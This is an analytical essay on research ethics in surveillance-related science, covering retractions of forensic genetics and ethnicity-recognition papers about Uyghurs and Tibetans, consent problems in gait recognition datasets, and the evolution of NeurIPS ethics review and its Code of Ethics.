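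In an early case, the *International Journal of Legal Medicine* retracted a study of Uyghur, Kazakh and Hui men. Three of its authors worked for the Karamay Municipal Public Security Bureau, which the United States had sanctioned in October 2019 for its part in the repression in Xinjiang. When the publisher, Springer Nature, raised the issues of ethics and consent, the corresponding author admitted that his ethics committee had never approved the study, although the paper said it had, and asked for a retraction. Retraction Watch reported that Springer Nature had by then attached notes to 28 other papers in three journals.

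How quickly a publisher acted probably depended more on its procedures than on the strength of the evidence. *PLOS ONE* took three months over a study of Tibetan blood samples. *Molecular Genetics & Genomic Medicine* took more than two and a half years over similar complaints, and acted long after members of its board had resigned. Ablet's *Researcher concerned about 'unethical' Chinese police and Uyghur DNA research* gives the number as eight of 25, while *Nature* counted nine. Moreau told *Nature* that the "inordinate delays" amounted to editorial misconduct. Publishers replied that the investigations are complex. That is fair where the records are in Chinese and the authors do not answer, but it does not explain why 47 of the 74 papers still under investigation in January 2024 carried no warning for readers.

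### Software that predicts criminality

Mahdi Hashemi and Margeret Hall reported in the *Journal of Big Data* that a neural network could separate photographs of criminals from photographs of other people with 97% accuracy. If the two sets of pictures come from different sources, a network can score well by recognising the type of photograph. A criminal record also reflects whom the police arrest and whom courts convict, so it is a poor measure of any criminal tendency that a face might show. Hashemi and Hall (2020) withdrew the paper in *Retraction Note* because they had not sought approval from their ethics committee for a study using human biometric data, rather than because of these objections.

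In June 2020 a group calling itself the Coalition for Critical Technology campaigned against a similar paper from Harrisburg University in Pennsylvania, *A Deep Neural Network Model to Predict Criminality Using Image Processing*. According to a university press release, Springer Nature was about to publish it in a book series. VentureBeat reported that the coalition's open letter had passed 1,000 signatures. The signatories demanded that the publisher drop the paper, condemn the use of criminal justice statistics to predict criminality and acknowledge its past role in encouraging such work, according to a report carried by the security site Vulners. They also asked all publishers to refuse similar studies.

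Springer Nature told reporters that it had never accepted the paper and that the series editor had rejected it after peer review, before the letter appeared. If so, the protest did not cause the rejection, although it may have ruled out a reversal. The publisher did not have to decide whether harm alone was enough reason to reject the paper.

The letter made it easy to avoid the question of whether harm alone can justify retraction, because it alleged both harm and error. It objected to "repeatedly debunked, socially harmful research", as quoted in *Heavyweight AI research group says using biometric data to predict criminality*. An editor who agreed that the method was unsound could reject the paper on ordinary scientific grounds. Critics of ethnicity recognition can't rely on that argument, because a classifier that sorts Uyghur from Han faces may work quite well, and working well is what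 makes it useful to the police. Editors therefore have to face the question only for ethnicity recognition and forensic genetics.

### Cases from 2025 and 2026

Editors have continued to rely on consent and ethics approval as grounds for retraction. The Swiss publisher Frontiers retracted a study of Xinjiang's ethnic groups after the responsible ethics committee could not confirm that it had reviewed the work (Frontiers Editorial Office, 2024). On 23 December 2025, it retracted a study of the Qiang, a minority in south-west China, more than three years after publication (Frontiers Editorial Office, 2025). It found that the authors had failed to obtain appropriate consent for collecting and using identifiable data, which goes further than saying consent could not be verified. The authors opposed both retractions.

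In 2023 Oxford University Press took over publishing *Forensic Sciences Research*, which is owned by the forensic academy under China's Ministry of Justice. In 2024 the journal published an *Expression of Concern* about a study of the Xibe minority and an *Expression of Concern* about a study of Uyghurs. It questioned the consent in both studies and, in the Xibe study, whether the ethics approval applied to the research. Cherwell's *Oxford University Press ceases publication of Chinese-owned journal following ethical concerns* (2025) reported that the press had retracted two papers with several authors from Chinese police authorities and would stop publishing the journal after its 2025 volume. Losing the prestige of a famous publisher may limit future work more than the retractions do, but the journal can continue elsewhere, and one of its editors said that its foundations were strong.

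### The argument for retracting on grounds of harm

Moreau does not think that consent should be the only test. In The Intercept he also called for journals to retract "research clearly linked to serious harm". The argument for doing so has four premises:

1. Methods and databases that pick out members of a persecuted group help the state to persecute them.
2. Publication in international journals contributes to their development or use.
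3. Publishers share responsibility for harm to which they knowingly contribute.
4. Retraction reduces that harm by enough to justify its cost to science.

If all four are true, a publisher should retract such a paper even when every consent form is in order.

Wiley's main defence of the Dalian paper was that it described a technology and no particular application. The persecution of Uyghurs is well documented. Human Rights Watch's *China* (2026) described a decade of severe repression of Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims that amounts to crimes against humanity. The demand for the method is also well documented, since Chinese firms have offered recognition of Uyghur or Tibetan faces in government contracts. Wiley could accept all this and still maintain that the blame lies with whoever turns a published method into a police tool.

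The Prindle Institute traces this defence to an old distinction between pure and applied science. The founders of the first scientific societies promised to leave moral concerns aside in return for funding and freedom of inquiry. In the twentieth century the physicist Percy Bridgman argued that society, not the discoverer, must decide how to use a discovery. The philosopher Heather Douglas has replied that scientists have the same duty as everyone else not to act recklessly or negligently, and that they cannot pass this duty on because outsiders often lack the technical knowledge to see what a result makes possible.

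Wiley's distinction works for much of computer vision. A better method for finding the corners of the eyes can serve a camera, a doctor or a police force, and its authors cannot know which. The distinction works badly for a classifier whose categories are "Uyghur", "Tibetan" and "Korean", because the choice of categories already specifies much of the application. The Prindle Institute adds that Wiley undercut its own argument by treating consent as relevant, since subjects cannot give informed consent without knowing what the research is for. So a publisher cannot ignore purpose altogether, though it could require researchers to disclose a purpose without judging it.

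Wiley also claimed that research benefits from including faces that aren't white. This did not fit the Dalian paper, but a stronger argument is that ethnicity classifiers could help testers find out whether a face recognition system fails more often on one group. Testers need to know which group each face belongs to, and a classifier could label millions of pictures cheaply. But testers can get more reliable labels by asking volunteers to describe themselves, and this doesn't require software that can pick strangers out of a crowd.

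For the Dalian paper, the hardest claim to support is that publication made a difference. Its recognition accuracy was poor, Coda Story found no sign that police or companies had used it, and DeepGlint was already selling Uyghur recognition. Chinese firms have capable engineers who do not need an American journal to teach them how to build it. If publication contributes to harm only by spreading technical methods, the argument from harm largely fails here.

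Moreau relies instead on academic credit, arguing that journals should deny international publication to researchers who do this work. In forensic genetics, credit may also help researchers obtain samples. Moreau told The Intercept that researchers often make people co-authors in return for collecting samples and data. The *Human Genetics* paper on 38,000 men had 30 authors, at least nine of whom belonged to police departments or academies. In the *Nature* count, 60% of the reported papers had at least one author from law enforcement. Refusing such papers takes away part of the reward, but it probably does not stop the sampling, because the authorities also collect DNA on a mass scale for their own purposes.

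Cooperation between scientists has had more direct effects than publication. Munsterhjelm (2024) reports in *Crimes against Humanity in Xinjiang and the Crisis in Forensic Genetics* that Kenneth Kidd of Yale University shared 2,266 DNA samples with the Ministry of Public Security's forensic institute in Beijing. The institute used them in research and in patents on inferring ancestry that targeted Uyghurs. Foreign scientists supplied something that the police lacked, which is stronger evidence of a contribution than any of the retracted papers provides. This suggests that controlling the sharing of samples matters more than controlling publication.

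The main worry about making publishers responsible for preventing harm is that they would have no clear place to stop. Anil Jain, the biometrics researcher who advised the Chinese conference, has warned against curtailing scientific exchange. Police in many countries misuse face recognition, so an editor asked to prevent harm would soon be ranking governments. Reviewers might then hold nationality against authors who have no connection to the police.

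This danger is real, because some critics did want broad measures. *Science journal editor says he quit over China boycott article* (Weaver, 2021) reports that David Curtis resigned as editor of *Annals of Human Genetics*, a Wiley journal, after the publisher vetoed a call to boycott Chinese science. Curtis also told *Nature* that he could no longer judge Chinese submissions impartially, because he doubted their claims of consent. By contrast, a publisher quoted in South China Morning Post's *China's genetic profiling research faces pushback from academic journals over ethics concerns* saw no merit in boycotting a whole country and preferred to assess each paper. Moreau's demand is compatible with that approach, because he asks editors to look at the method, the people studied and the authors' employers, which are usually visible in the paper.

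Springer Nature, the IEEE and MDPI all tightened their consent rules between 2019 and 2021, accepting some responsibility for how authors obtain data. They have not extended this to judging what others do with the results. An editor can check a consent form, but predicting what police will do is usually guesswork. It involves much less guesswork when police officers are among the authors and the same police already run the programme that critics fear.

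Anyone who wants the method can still read a retracted paper, and the data often remain available. The anonymous profiles from the *Human Genetics* paper were in the Y-Chromosome Haplotype Reference Database, a German collection that police around the world consult. After the retraction, its managers removed the profiles collected for that paper, but thousands of others the paper had described remained because they came from earlier publications. More than two dozen other papers had already used the retracted paper's findings.

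Retraction therefore does little to prevent the use of a method, but it withdraws academic credit, warns other editors, and has led to the removal of some data. Those benefits justify it for a narrow class of papers, in which police took part in research designed to identify members of a group that the same authorities are persecuting. Retracting these papers does little harm to science, since the text remains available. Editors could get most of the benefit sooner by rejecting such papers at submission. Governments can, at least in principle, act against the users themselves. In October 2026 the United States banned imports from three Chinese genomics companies over claims that they had collected genetic material used to track minorities in Xinjiang, according to AFP's *US bans imports from Chinese genomics companies over forced labour concerns* (2026).

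### Consent under police coercion

Many critics prefer the argument that Uyghurs in Xinjiang are not free to refuse, because it does not depend on what happens after publication.

Abduweli Ayup, a Uyghur linguist whom police arrested in Kashgar in 2013, told *Nature* that he had signed letters as a prisoner stating that he gave blood freely. He trusts no consent form from Xinjiang, especially since about 2014, because people outside prison are afraid too. In *DNA Phenotyping Experiment on Uighurs Raises Ethical Questions About Informed Consent*, Brown also distinguishes detainees, who plainly had no choice, from everyone else, whose fear of being detained next makes valid consent doubtful. Reasonable people could disagree about the second group, because a Uyghur patient may sincerely want to join a trial of a new medicine, and a general climate of fear does not prove that a particular person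 agreed out of fear.

Moreau proposes a more specific test, under which the mere presence of a police officer in a community suffering mass persecution makes consent invalid. The test mattered for a 2018 paper in *Scientific Reports* on 1,842 people from four ethnic groups in Xinjiang. In an email, Atif Adnan told Dennis McNevin, an Australian colleague and co-author, that an officer had been present when the team collected samples and consent, and that some donors gave only a thumbprint while a local guide signed the form for them. Adnan later told *Nature* that neither thing had happened and that he did not know why he had written about a police officer. McNevin said he had no evidence of coercion. Such a dispute is hard to settle from abroad, but an editor can at least ask about it, because it concerns a fact about one study.

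Publishers have avoided endorsing the general argument that nobody in Xinjiang can consent. In its notice, quoted by Lhamo in *Non-consensual DNA samples of Tibetans, Uyghurs used in Chinese research papers*, *Human Genetics* reported only that it could not "fully verify" whether consent was appropriate. One reason for caution is that the argument has no obvious limit. Editors who accepted it would have to reject every study of people there, including studies of cancer or childhood illness, and a whole population would be excluded from medical research because its government mistreats it.

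This objection has little force in forensic genetics. According to Pesquisa FAPESP, more than 20% of the published research on forensic population genetics in China from 2011 to 2018 concerned Uyghurs, who make up less than 1% of the population. Moreau gave Retraction Watch a similar estimate, that researchers study Uyghurs 30 times and Tibetans 40 times as intensively as Han Chinese, relative to their numbers. A pause would hardly make Uyghurs invisible to science. It could still lead police to overstate DNA evidence against suspects, because they use reference databases to estimate how common a DNA profile is. If a group is missing, they may treat a profile that is common within it as rare.

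Medical and social research is different. In October 2026 a Springer Nature journal published a study of asthma among Uyghur children in Kashgar. Kashgar Times (2026), in *Stolen Uyghur Children*, an online newsletter critical of Beijing, argued that the study's field data inadvertently revealed that boarding schools were mandatory and many fathers were absent. If that reading is right, a ban on all research with Uyghur participants would have suppressed evidence of the mistreatment that justified the ban. The parents may still have been unable to refuse to take part, but their answers could help sick children, whereas a database of their DNA would mainly help the police.

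Consulting the community as well as the individual is one way to avoid both blanket acceptance and blanket exclusion. Munsterhjelm wants such consultation for all research with Indigenous and vulnerable peoples. He cites the Karitiana and Surui of Brazil, whom researchers sampled in 1987 and who have repeatedly asked for an end to research on their DNA. Maria De Ungria, a geneticist in the Philippines, told *Nature* that if Uyghurs did not want their DNA in a database, scientists would have to respect that. The Uyghur Human Rights Project was preparing a statement saying they did not, but it is based in Washington, and Uyghurs in Xinjiang cannot safely confirm or contradict it. Martin Zieger, a forensic geneticist at the University of Bern, preferred to remove data when a journal retracts a paper for lack of consent. This rule is easier to apply, but it leaves the decision with publishers,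 most of whom had not finished their investigations.

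## What happened with gait recognition

Gait recognition raises the same worry as ethnicity recognition, that police can single people out in public without their knowledge. But no public campaign to retract a gait recognition paper is known, nor any retraction on ethical grounds. Some objections may have stayed private, because editors do not usually announce complaints they reject. Still, the Stanford student Krohn, in *Gait Recognition in Interaction with Queer Citizens*, contrasted the public reckoning over face recognition with the lack of any similar debate about gait. Shen and colleagues, who work on gait recognition, called its security and privacy a "neglected but significant topic".

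Critics of gait recognition directed their objections at the Chinese police and the company that supplied them, not at research papers.

### From the Chinese Academy of Sciences to the police

Gait recognition research received security funding long before the technology had customers. Shen and colleagues credit much of its early growth to Human Identification at a Distance, a programme of the US military research agency DARPA that produced new methods and datasets. The Institute of Automation at the Chinese Academy of Sciences (CASIA) was a leading centre in China, and several gait datasets have its initials in their names.

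In October 2017 Huang Yongzhen, an associate researcher at the institute, described a system that could identify a person up to 50 metres away, even one hiding their face, according to Biometric Update's *Chinese researchers reveal advances in gait recognition*. By 2018 he was chief executive of Watrix, a start-up he had co-founded, which advertised the same range. The press reports link the institute to the company through Huang but give no details of any transfer of software.

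Krohn reports that Watrix had raised $14.5 million and sold a product that searched security camera footage for a suspect after the user supplied a clip of that person walking. Martin reported in *Chinese cities roll out gait-recognition technology, alarming human rights campaigners* that the authorities in Beijing and Shanghai had used the technology to spot jaywalkers and, with other methods, to track down suspects. In South China Morning Post's *Chinese police test gait-recognition technology from AI start-up Watrix*, Huang wrote that gait recognition has an advantage over face recognition because it doesn't need people's cooperation.

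The company put the software's accuracy at 94%, but press reports did not describe the test behind that figure. The software took ten minutes to search one hour of video, according to the Associated Press, as relayed by Rappler. At that rate, a single system would need almost 17 days to search one day of footage from 100 cameras. In 2018, therefore, the product was more useful to police for reviewing footage after an incident than for following everyone in a city.

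Sophie Richardson, then China director at Human Rights Watch, objected that such technology collects information about people "without their knowledge and consent", so they learn of it only when someone uses it against them. The same objection applies to some of the datasets researchers use to train gait recognition systems.

### How researchers recorded the walkers

Gait researchers have long relied on CASIA-B, which the Institute of Automation released in 2006. It contains 13,640 recordings of 124 people, 93 of them men, who walked past 11 cameras normally, with a bag and in a coat. OU-MVLP, a Japanese dataset from 2018, covers 10,307 people. Both teams filmed in controlled indoor settings, where participants would have known they were being recorded. This does not show what they agreed to, and no one in 2006 could have foreseen all the later uses of the data.

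One of those uses appeared in August 2026 in *Who Remains, What Changes*. Fei, Wang and colleagues (2026) had an AI model describe the clothes and bags of CASIA-B's participants, who had walked through a laboratory twenty years earlier. The team then used the videos and descriptions to train software to find a person from a video clip plus a written instruction. Their example was an investigator looking for the same person in a blue shirt and different trousers.

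Two more recent datasets contain people who never volunteered. GREW (2021) has 26,345 people filmed by 882 cameras in public places, and Gait3D (2022) has 4,000 people filmed by 39 cameras in a shop. Researchers wanted such footage to narrow the gap between laboratory and street accuracy. *MultiGait* (Todt, Dissert and colleagues, 2026) criticises both datasets because only signs notified passers-by, and calls it "questionable" whether this amounts to voluntary and informed participation.

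The criticism is fair. A passer-by may miss a sign, and a shopper who reads it can avoid being recorded only by shopping elsewhere. It is also hard to explain on a sign that other teams will receive the recordings for years and use them to improve police technology.

Todt and colleagues, who work in Germany, obtained consent from each participant. They paid each volunteer 15 euros for a first session of about an hour, obtained approval from their university's ethics commission, and explained that European data protection law gives biometric data special protection. They asked separately for permission to share the recordings with other researchers, and 183 of the 199 participants agreed. If the pedestrians in GREW had refused at the same rate, the dataset would have lost about 2,100 people. The actual refusal rate would probably have been higher, because Todt and colleagues asked people who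 had already volunteered.

Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) recorded 1,015 people with five kinds of sensor for *MMGait* and obtained written consent from all of them. Academic researchers can therefore collect a somewhat larger dataset with proper consent and equally rich recordings than Todt and colleagues thought possible. But a dataset the size of GREW would need the consent of 26 times as many people, and volunteers on a marked route do not behave like a crowd in a street. Researchers who want both realism and scale still have a strong incentive to film strangers.

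Researchers' dataset comparisons do little to counter that incentive. The tables in *MultiGait* and *MMGait* list the number of people, camera angles and sensors for each dataset, but have no column for consent.

### Why gait papers escaped a campaign

Unlike the Wiley paper, a typical gait paper does not mention an ethnic group. The abstract that Os Keyes posted in 2019 named Uyghurs, so readers could see at once who might suffer. A gait paper reports that a new network finds the right person a few percentage points more often.

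Police can use gait recognition to track an ethnic group even if the system has no ethnic labels. They decide whose recordings go into the gallery, and if they fill it with recordings of Uyghurs, the system will track individual Uyghurs. Researchers also collect labels that others could use to classify people by ethnicity. In a study of privacy risks, Todt and colleagues asked participants for their skin colour and for their nationality "as a proxy for origin/ethnicity". They did not try to predict either from gait, and their sample is too small and uniform to support a good classifier, but a larger dataset with the same labels could.

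Most gait researchers download existing recordings. This also protects their papers, because someone who objects on grounds of consent has to go back to the people who did the filming. In *Vocabulary-Guided Gait Recognition*, Huang, Hou and colleagues (2026) tested their method on five public datasets, including GREW and Gait3D, and answered on the NeurIPS paper checklist that their work did not involve research with human subjects.

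A complaint about the original GREW and Gait3D papers would be stronger. Unlike the older papers on minority faces, they appeared after the IEEE's consent policy took effect, at conferences it co-sponsored in 2021 and 2022. The IEEE might still accept posted signs instead of signatures if an ethics committee had approved them, but nobody is known to have asked it.

The people recorded in gait datasets are best placed to complain, but they probably don't know they are in the data. Someone may recognise their own photograph in a face dataset, and creators have withdrawn several of those, but gait researchers mostly share silhouettes, in which few people would recognise themselves.

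Krohn notes that gait recognition was also much less common than face recognition, and that FST Biometrics, an Israeli competitor of Watrix, had closed after technical difficulties and infighting.

The lack of ethnic labels is probably the main reason the campaign did not reach the gait datasets. The Dalian students at least sat for their photographs, whereas the pedestrians in GREW never agreed to take part, so a campaign driven mainly by concern for consent would have included the gait datasets too. As in forensic genetics, papers drew scrutiny largely because critics feared misuse.

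### Reading emotion, deception and other traits from a walk

Some gait researchers classify people instead of identifying them. In *Attribute-Centric Vision-Language Alignment for Fine-Grained Gait Understanding*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) introduced RA-GAR, a dataset of 1,001 people with labels for 15 attributes, including gender, age, body mass, a hunched back and a limp. They suggest these labels could help find a person whose identity is unknown. They left out emotional states, although MA-Gait, a smaller dataset from 2024, had included some. Other researchers have tried to detect deception from the way people walk.

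Hou and colleagues do not say why they left out emotion, but their criteria suggest a reason, since each attribute had to be visible in the recording. To get enough examples of rare attributes, they asked participants to imitate some, such as dragging their feet, and three annotators checked that the walk matched the label. Annotators cannot check sadness or dishonesty in this way. Researchers have to rely on actors, participants' own reports or onlookers' impressions, and software trained on actors may learn only what acted sadness looks like. Deception is even harder to study because a volunteer who lies at an experimenter's request has little to lose, unlike a suspect.

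People can also change how they walk. Krohn cites psychological experiments in which participants altered their movements and so changed what observers concluded about their sex and sexual orientation. Huang Yongzhen has insisted that limping or hunching over will not fool his software. Even if he is right about identity, that would not show that software can distinguish real feelings from acted ones.

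Krohn is mainly concerned about systems that infer sexual orientation and gender. Accurate inferences could expose gay people in places where that is dangerous, and wrong ones could subject transgender people to searches and harassment. The training data make errors likely. Only 31 of CASIA-B's participants were women, so researchers who wanted a balanced test of gender classification often cut the men to 31, and the labels allowed only two genders. These objections also apply to inferring emotion and deception, because both correct and mistaken results can cause harm.

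### The 2025 competition

The International Competition on Human Identification at a Distance has run every year since 2020 and shares its name with DARPA's old programme. *Human Identification at a Distance* (Ma, Zhang et al., 2026), a report by the organisers and leading teams, describes such identification as "crucial for public security and surveillance". Watrix sponsored the 2025 edition and supplied the software that turned the videos into silhouettes. Huang Yongzhen co-wrote the report, as did Shiqi Yu, who led the work on CASIA-B nearly two decades earlier.

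The organisers used recordings of 859 people, made in 2022 with the approval of a university ethics board. Teams received one labelled walk for each person and had to match unlabelled walks to these, often despite changes in clothing, bag or camera angle. They had to bring their own training data. A team from the Japanese company Fujitsu did best of the 23 in the final phase, ranking the right person first in 94.2% of searches.

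That result is impressive, since the team had trained mostly on other people filmed elsewhere. The software still named the wrong person in about one of every 17 searches, even though the right person was always on file. Some teams used a matching method that limits how often the software can name the same person. This helps in a competition, where everyone appears equally often, but not on a street. The organisers acknowledge that their recordings lack bad weather, dense crowds and low-resolution footage.

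In *MMGait*, Hou and colleagues tested DeepGaitV2, the network family that all nine leading teams used, on people who had changed clothes. It ranked the right person first in 73.7% of searches when the gallery of candidates held only normal walks from one angle, but in 47.0% when the researchers added their other recordings of the wrong people. Todt and colleagues found that most camera-based systems were more than 98% accurate when trained and tested on recordings from the same day, but none reached 80% when the test recordings came from a different session.

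Teams in the competition also used both academic and commercial data. Fujitsu's team reached 93.8% with public datasets, including Gait3D, and gained a final 0.4 points by adding the company's own recordings of 1,006 people. Another company, Everspry, trained partly on security camera footage from around office premises, and the report does not mention whether the people filmed had consented. Ma and colleagues discuss privacy mainly as an obstacle to collecting more data, and suggest using AI-generated videos of walkers to get around it.

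### What ethics sections promise

Before 2020, neither NeurIPS nor the IEEE had the rules that might have prompted gait researchers to write about ethics. By 2026, several gait papers had detailed ethics sections, though their contents varied widely.

| Dataset or method | People recorded | Consent | Conditions of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiGait, by Todt and colleagues | 199 volunteers | Ethics approval, with a separate choice about sharing | On request, for non-commercial research |
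| MMGait, by Hou and colleagues | 1,015 volunteers | Written | On application, for research only, no redistribution |
| RA-GAR, by Hou and colleagues | 1,001 volunteers | Written, from guardians where necessary | On application, for research only, no attempts to identify participants |
| *GaitFace* | 70 volunteers | Explicit, with ethics approval | Planned public release |
| Gait-World, by Huang and colleagues | None, reuses public datasets | Statement that the datasets are public and approved for academic use | No surveillance use under the licence |
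| ComposeGait, by Fei and colleagues | None, reuses CASIA-B and one other dataset | No ethics section in the main text | Planned public release |

Researchers who filmed new participants described consent in some detail. Those who reused old recordings had no consent form to describe, and wrote either a policy on future use or nothing. Huang and colleagues wrote the most detailed policy, probably partly because of the NeurIPS checklist, where two of their answers refer to the policy. They list covert surveillance and use without informed consent among the risks, and promise to require approval for each access request, log usage, revoke access after a breach and announce the breach publicly.

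This policy has several problems. Elsewhere on the checklist, the authors promise to make their code openly available if the paper is accepted, which is hard to reconcile with approving each request. Their licence rules out surveillance but also requires users to document "consent or a clear legal mandate", and a police force may well claim a legal mandate. Two of the five authors list Watrix as their only affiliation, and Huang Yongzhen lists it alongside his university. A licence does not ordinarily stop the owners of software from using their own methods commercially.

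Even a carefully drafted licence is hard to enforce. A dataset's creators can refuse applicants and stop supplying anyone who breaks the rules, but they cannot retrieve copies already on other people's computers. They would also struggle to detect a breach, because they cannot tell from a finished product which recordings its developers used. A company that enters a competition can plausibly describe its work as research, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether the same model later goes into a product.

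Withdrawing consent is difficult too. Hou and colleagues let MMGait's participants ask to be removed from later releases, but say that they have kept no record linking participant numbers to names. This protects participants if someone steals the data, but to remove someone, the team would presumably have to recognise them in the recordings.

Access to the best long-range recordings is so limited that many academic and foreign teams cannot check published results. *GaitFace*, which is meant for research on border control, exists partly for this reason. Its creators argue for wider access, with explicit consent from the people recorded, and have not relied on banning particular uses.

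Licences can still have some effect. An application form gives the creators a list of who holds the data, and if someone breaks a signed promise, the creators have a documented breach to take to a university or journal. Publishers have acted on this kind of evidence. Access also matters commercially, since Fujitsu's team got almost all the way to its winning score with public datasets. Refusing access could slow down a new company, but it would do little to an established supplier with its own recordings.

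## The ethics rules conferences adopted

Huang and colleagues wrote the most detailed misuse policy among the recent gait papers, and they also had to complete the NeurIPS paper checklist. The checklist grew out of a rule that NeurIPS announced in February 2020. Other large AI conferences have adopted rules that vary in how much they require of authors.

### The first NeurIPS rules

NeurIPS's *Call For Papers* (2020) required authors to include a statement on the "potential broader impact" of their work, covering its ethical aspects and its good and bad consequences for society. The statement did not count towards the eight-page limit, and authors could write that it did not apply if their work was very theoretical.

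Michael Littman, the conference's communications chair, first said the statements would appear only in the final versions of accepted papers, according to VentureBeat's *NeurIPS requires AI researchers to account for societal impact* (2020). The organisers later asked for them in submissions so that reviewers could read them.

The review form, reproduced in NeurIPS's *Reviewer Guidelines* (2020), had separate questions on whether the authors had adequately discussed the impact of their work and whether the work itself raised ethical concerns, for example because its data reinforced unfair bias or its main purpose was to injure people. Reviewers had to leave such concerns out of their overall score. If the area chair, who oversees a group of submissions, shared a reviewer's concern, specialists in ethics and machine learning would also review the paper.

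Sources disagree on whether NeurIPS could reject a paper on ethical grounds alone in 2020. In its answers to authors' questions, NeurIPS (2020) said it would not reject a submission solely because of its impact section. Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues (2021) repeated this assurance in *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements*. Yet the organisers warned in the call for papers that a submission "may be rejected for ethical considerations" whatever its scientific quality. Both are correct, because a paper could be rejected for harmful data or a harmful purpose, but not for a careless impact statement alone.

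The program chairs used this power to reject four technically strong papers "because of ethical considerations", according to their own account, quoted in *The Ethics Board* (2021), a post on the theoretical computer science blog Computational Complexity. Authors had been warned months before the deadline. In *The recent NeurIPS call for papers*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Ofer (2020) identified the impact statement and the evaluation criteria as new.

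The ethics reviewers' authority was less clear. Littman told VentureBeat that a flagged paper would also need their positive assessment to be accepted, which sounds like a veto. In the chairs' account, the original reviewers, area chairs and program chairs all took part in the four rejections, so the ethics reviewers seem to have had only an advisory role. The chairs did not say publicly what was wrong with the four papers. Computational Complexity accepted that there could be legitimate reasons for rejection, but warned of a "fine line" between those and rejecting papers for their results or research questions.

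### The argument over impact statements

Synced's *YOLO Creator Joseph Redmon Stopped CV Research Due to Ethical Concerns* (2020) described the argument that the rule caused on Twitter within days. Maria Skoularidou, a doctoral student at Cambridge, suggested that writing a statement might lead authors to reconsider submitting their work. Roger Grosse, a machine learning researcher at the University of Toronto, asked for an example of a paper that someone should hold back for this reason.

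Joseph Redmon, who created YOLO, a widely used program for finding objects in images, said he had stopped doing computer vision research because its military uses and the threat to privacy "became impossible to ignore". He thought face recognition had more downside than upside and would not exist if enough researchers took its risks seriously. Kevin Zakka, a student at Stanford, replied that Redmon could have done more good by staying and using his reputation to raise awareness.

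Grosse objected that predicting AI's effects on society is difficult and needs specialists. He also expected the rule to "lead to trivialization of important issues", and suggested requiring corporate sponsors to publish statements about their own impact. Redmon thought difficulty was a very bad argument for researchers leaving the question to others. Deborah Raji, then at the AI Now Institute in New York, called such an attitude "a misunderstanding of your responsibility as a researcher".

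Some evidence supports Grosse's view that scientists are poor at this task. Prunkl and colleagues describe an experiment in which a British research funder asked nanoscience applicants to list the possible environmental, health and social effects of their projects. Most listed minor risks such as laboratory safety, and none mentioned future effects on society. In interviews, applicants said they lacked guidance and felt "out of their depth". The few who considered larger effects had brought in specialists from other fields, which suggests that researchers need help with the task more than they need to be exempted from it.

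The objection is also weaker for ethnicity recognition than for most machine learning. The inventor of a faster training method can't foresee everything people will do with it, but the Dalian researchers had mentioned public security, and their categories were the names of ethnic groups. Writing an honest impact statement for that paper would have taken little expertise.

Grosse's suggestion about sponsors would have covered companies that authors' statements miss. DeepGlint's sponsorship of the face recognition competition at Imperial College London ended only after a reporter asked about its work in Xinjiang. A required statement might have raised the issue earlier if the company had told the truth.

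Prunkl and colleagues, who were broadly sympathetic to the rule, expected it to help researchers notice risks and give policymakers more time to respond. They also warned that it could become a box-ticking exercise or create a false sense of security. Another weakness was that authors write the statement when the research is finished, whereas a university ethics board reviews a project before it starts. But the board mainly considers the people taking part, not what others might later do with the results.

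Funders are well placed to ask about harmful uses early. But Prunkl and colleagues found that funders' criteria tend to emphasise public benefit, so applicants have little reason to mention harm. Chinese government foundations funded the work on the Dalian photographs and Xinjiang University's database, and they were unlikely to object to police use.

### The 2021 checklist

NeurIPS dropped the separate statement after one year. In *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist*, program chairs Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2021) explained that authors wanted more guidance and more freedom over where to discuss these issues. The chairs introduced a list of questions on reproducibility, limitations, research ethics and harm to society. Every author had to answer "yes", "no" or "n/a" to each question and could add a short justification.

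The checklist broadened the duty to discuss harm but also weakened it. It asked specifically about negative effects, such as surveillance, so a list of benefits was no longer enough. But the discussion could now go anywhere in the paper and counted toward the page limit, which the chairs raised from eight pages to nine, so writing more about misuse left less room for the results. Authors could also answer "no" to some questions without risking rejection, because the chairs wanted to reward honesty.

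The 2020 ethics reviewers had worked without public criteria. A committee of machine learning researchers, AI ethicists and legal scholars wrote some in time for the 2021 submissions. *NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Guidelines* (Bengio, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2021) described a text in two parts, one on harm to society and the other on research practice, including whether people had consented to the use of their data.

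The organisers also began to send every flagged paper to ethics reviewers, including papers that were likely to fail on technical grounds. In *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* (Bengio, Raji and colleagues, 2021), the chairs described the reviews as "educational, not prohibitive". But the process depended on technical reviewers noticing a problem, and the chairs had to run a late keyword search of the submissions to find unflagged papers on biometric surveillance and withdrawn datasets.

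### The Code of Ethics

NeurIPS released a provisional Code of Ethics in 2022 and adopted the final version in April 2023, according to its *2024 Ethics Reviewers Guidelines*. *Announcing the NeurIPS Code of Ethics*, by Bengio, Luccioni and Raji, describes the code as the result of several years' work on standards for submissions.

Three parts of the Code, as published by NeurIPS, bear directly on ethnicity and gait recognition:

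- **Surveillance.** Researchers should consult local laws before collecting or analysing bulk surveillance data. "Surveillance should not be used to predict protected categories", or in any way that endangers people's well-being.
- **Human rights.** NeurIPS prohibits the circulation of work that facilitates illegal activity. It will only "strongly discourage" work that others could use to deny people rights such as privacy, liberty or freedom of religion.
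- **Withdrawn datasets.** Researchers should no longer use a dataset that its creators have taken down, "unless it is for the purposes of audit or critical assessment".

In its 2026 handbook for authors and reviewers, NeurIPS (2026) replaces "protected categories" with "gender, race, sexuality, or other protected characteristics", so the rule clearly covers predicting race from surveillance footage.

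The Code's outright prohibition covers only illegal acts, so it has little bearing on Xinjiang, where the police act under Chinese law and with the state's approval. A researcher who consulted local laws, as the Code advises, would probably find that they permitted the surveillance. The Code's weaker wording covers work that helps a government repress people lawfully. The only research goal that the Code rules out entirely is making weapons more lethal.

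The surveillance clause is also open to interpretation. Software that predicts ethnicity from street cameras clearly violates it. The Dalian students posed for their photographs, so the researchers could have replied that they had not used surveillance, even though police could later apply the method to camera footage. The rule on data would have been easier to enforce, because the Code requires researchers who create a dataset to obtain explicit consent or explain why they could not. The makers of a dataset like GREW could take the second option and explain that nobody can collect signatures from 26,000 passers-by.

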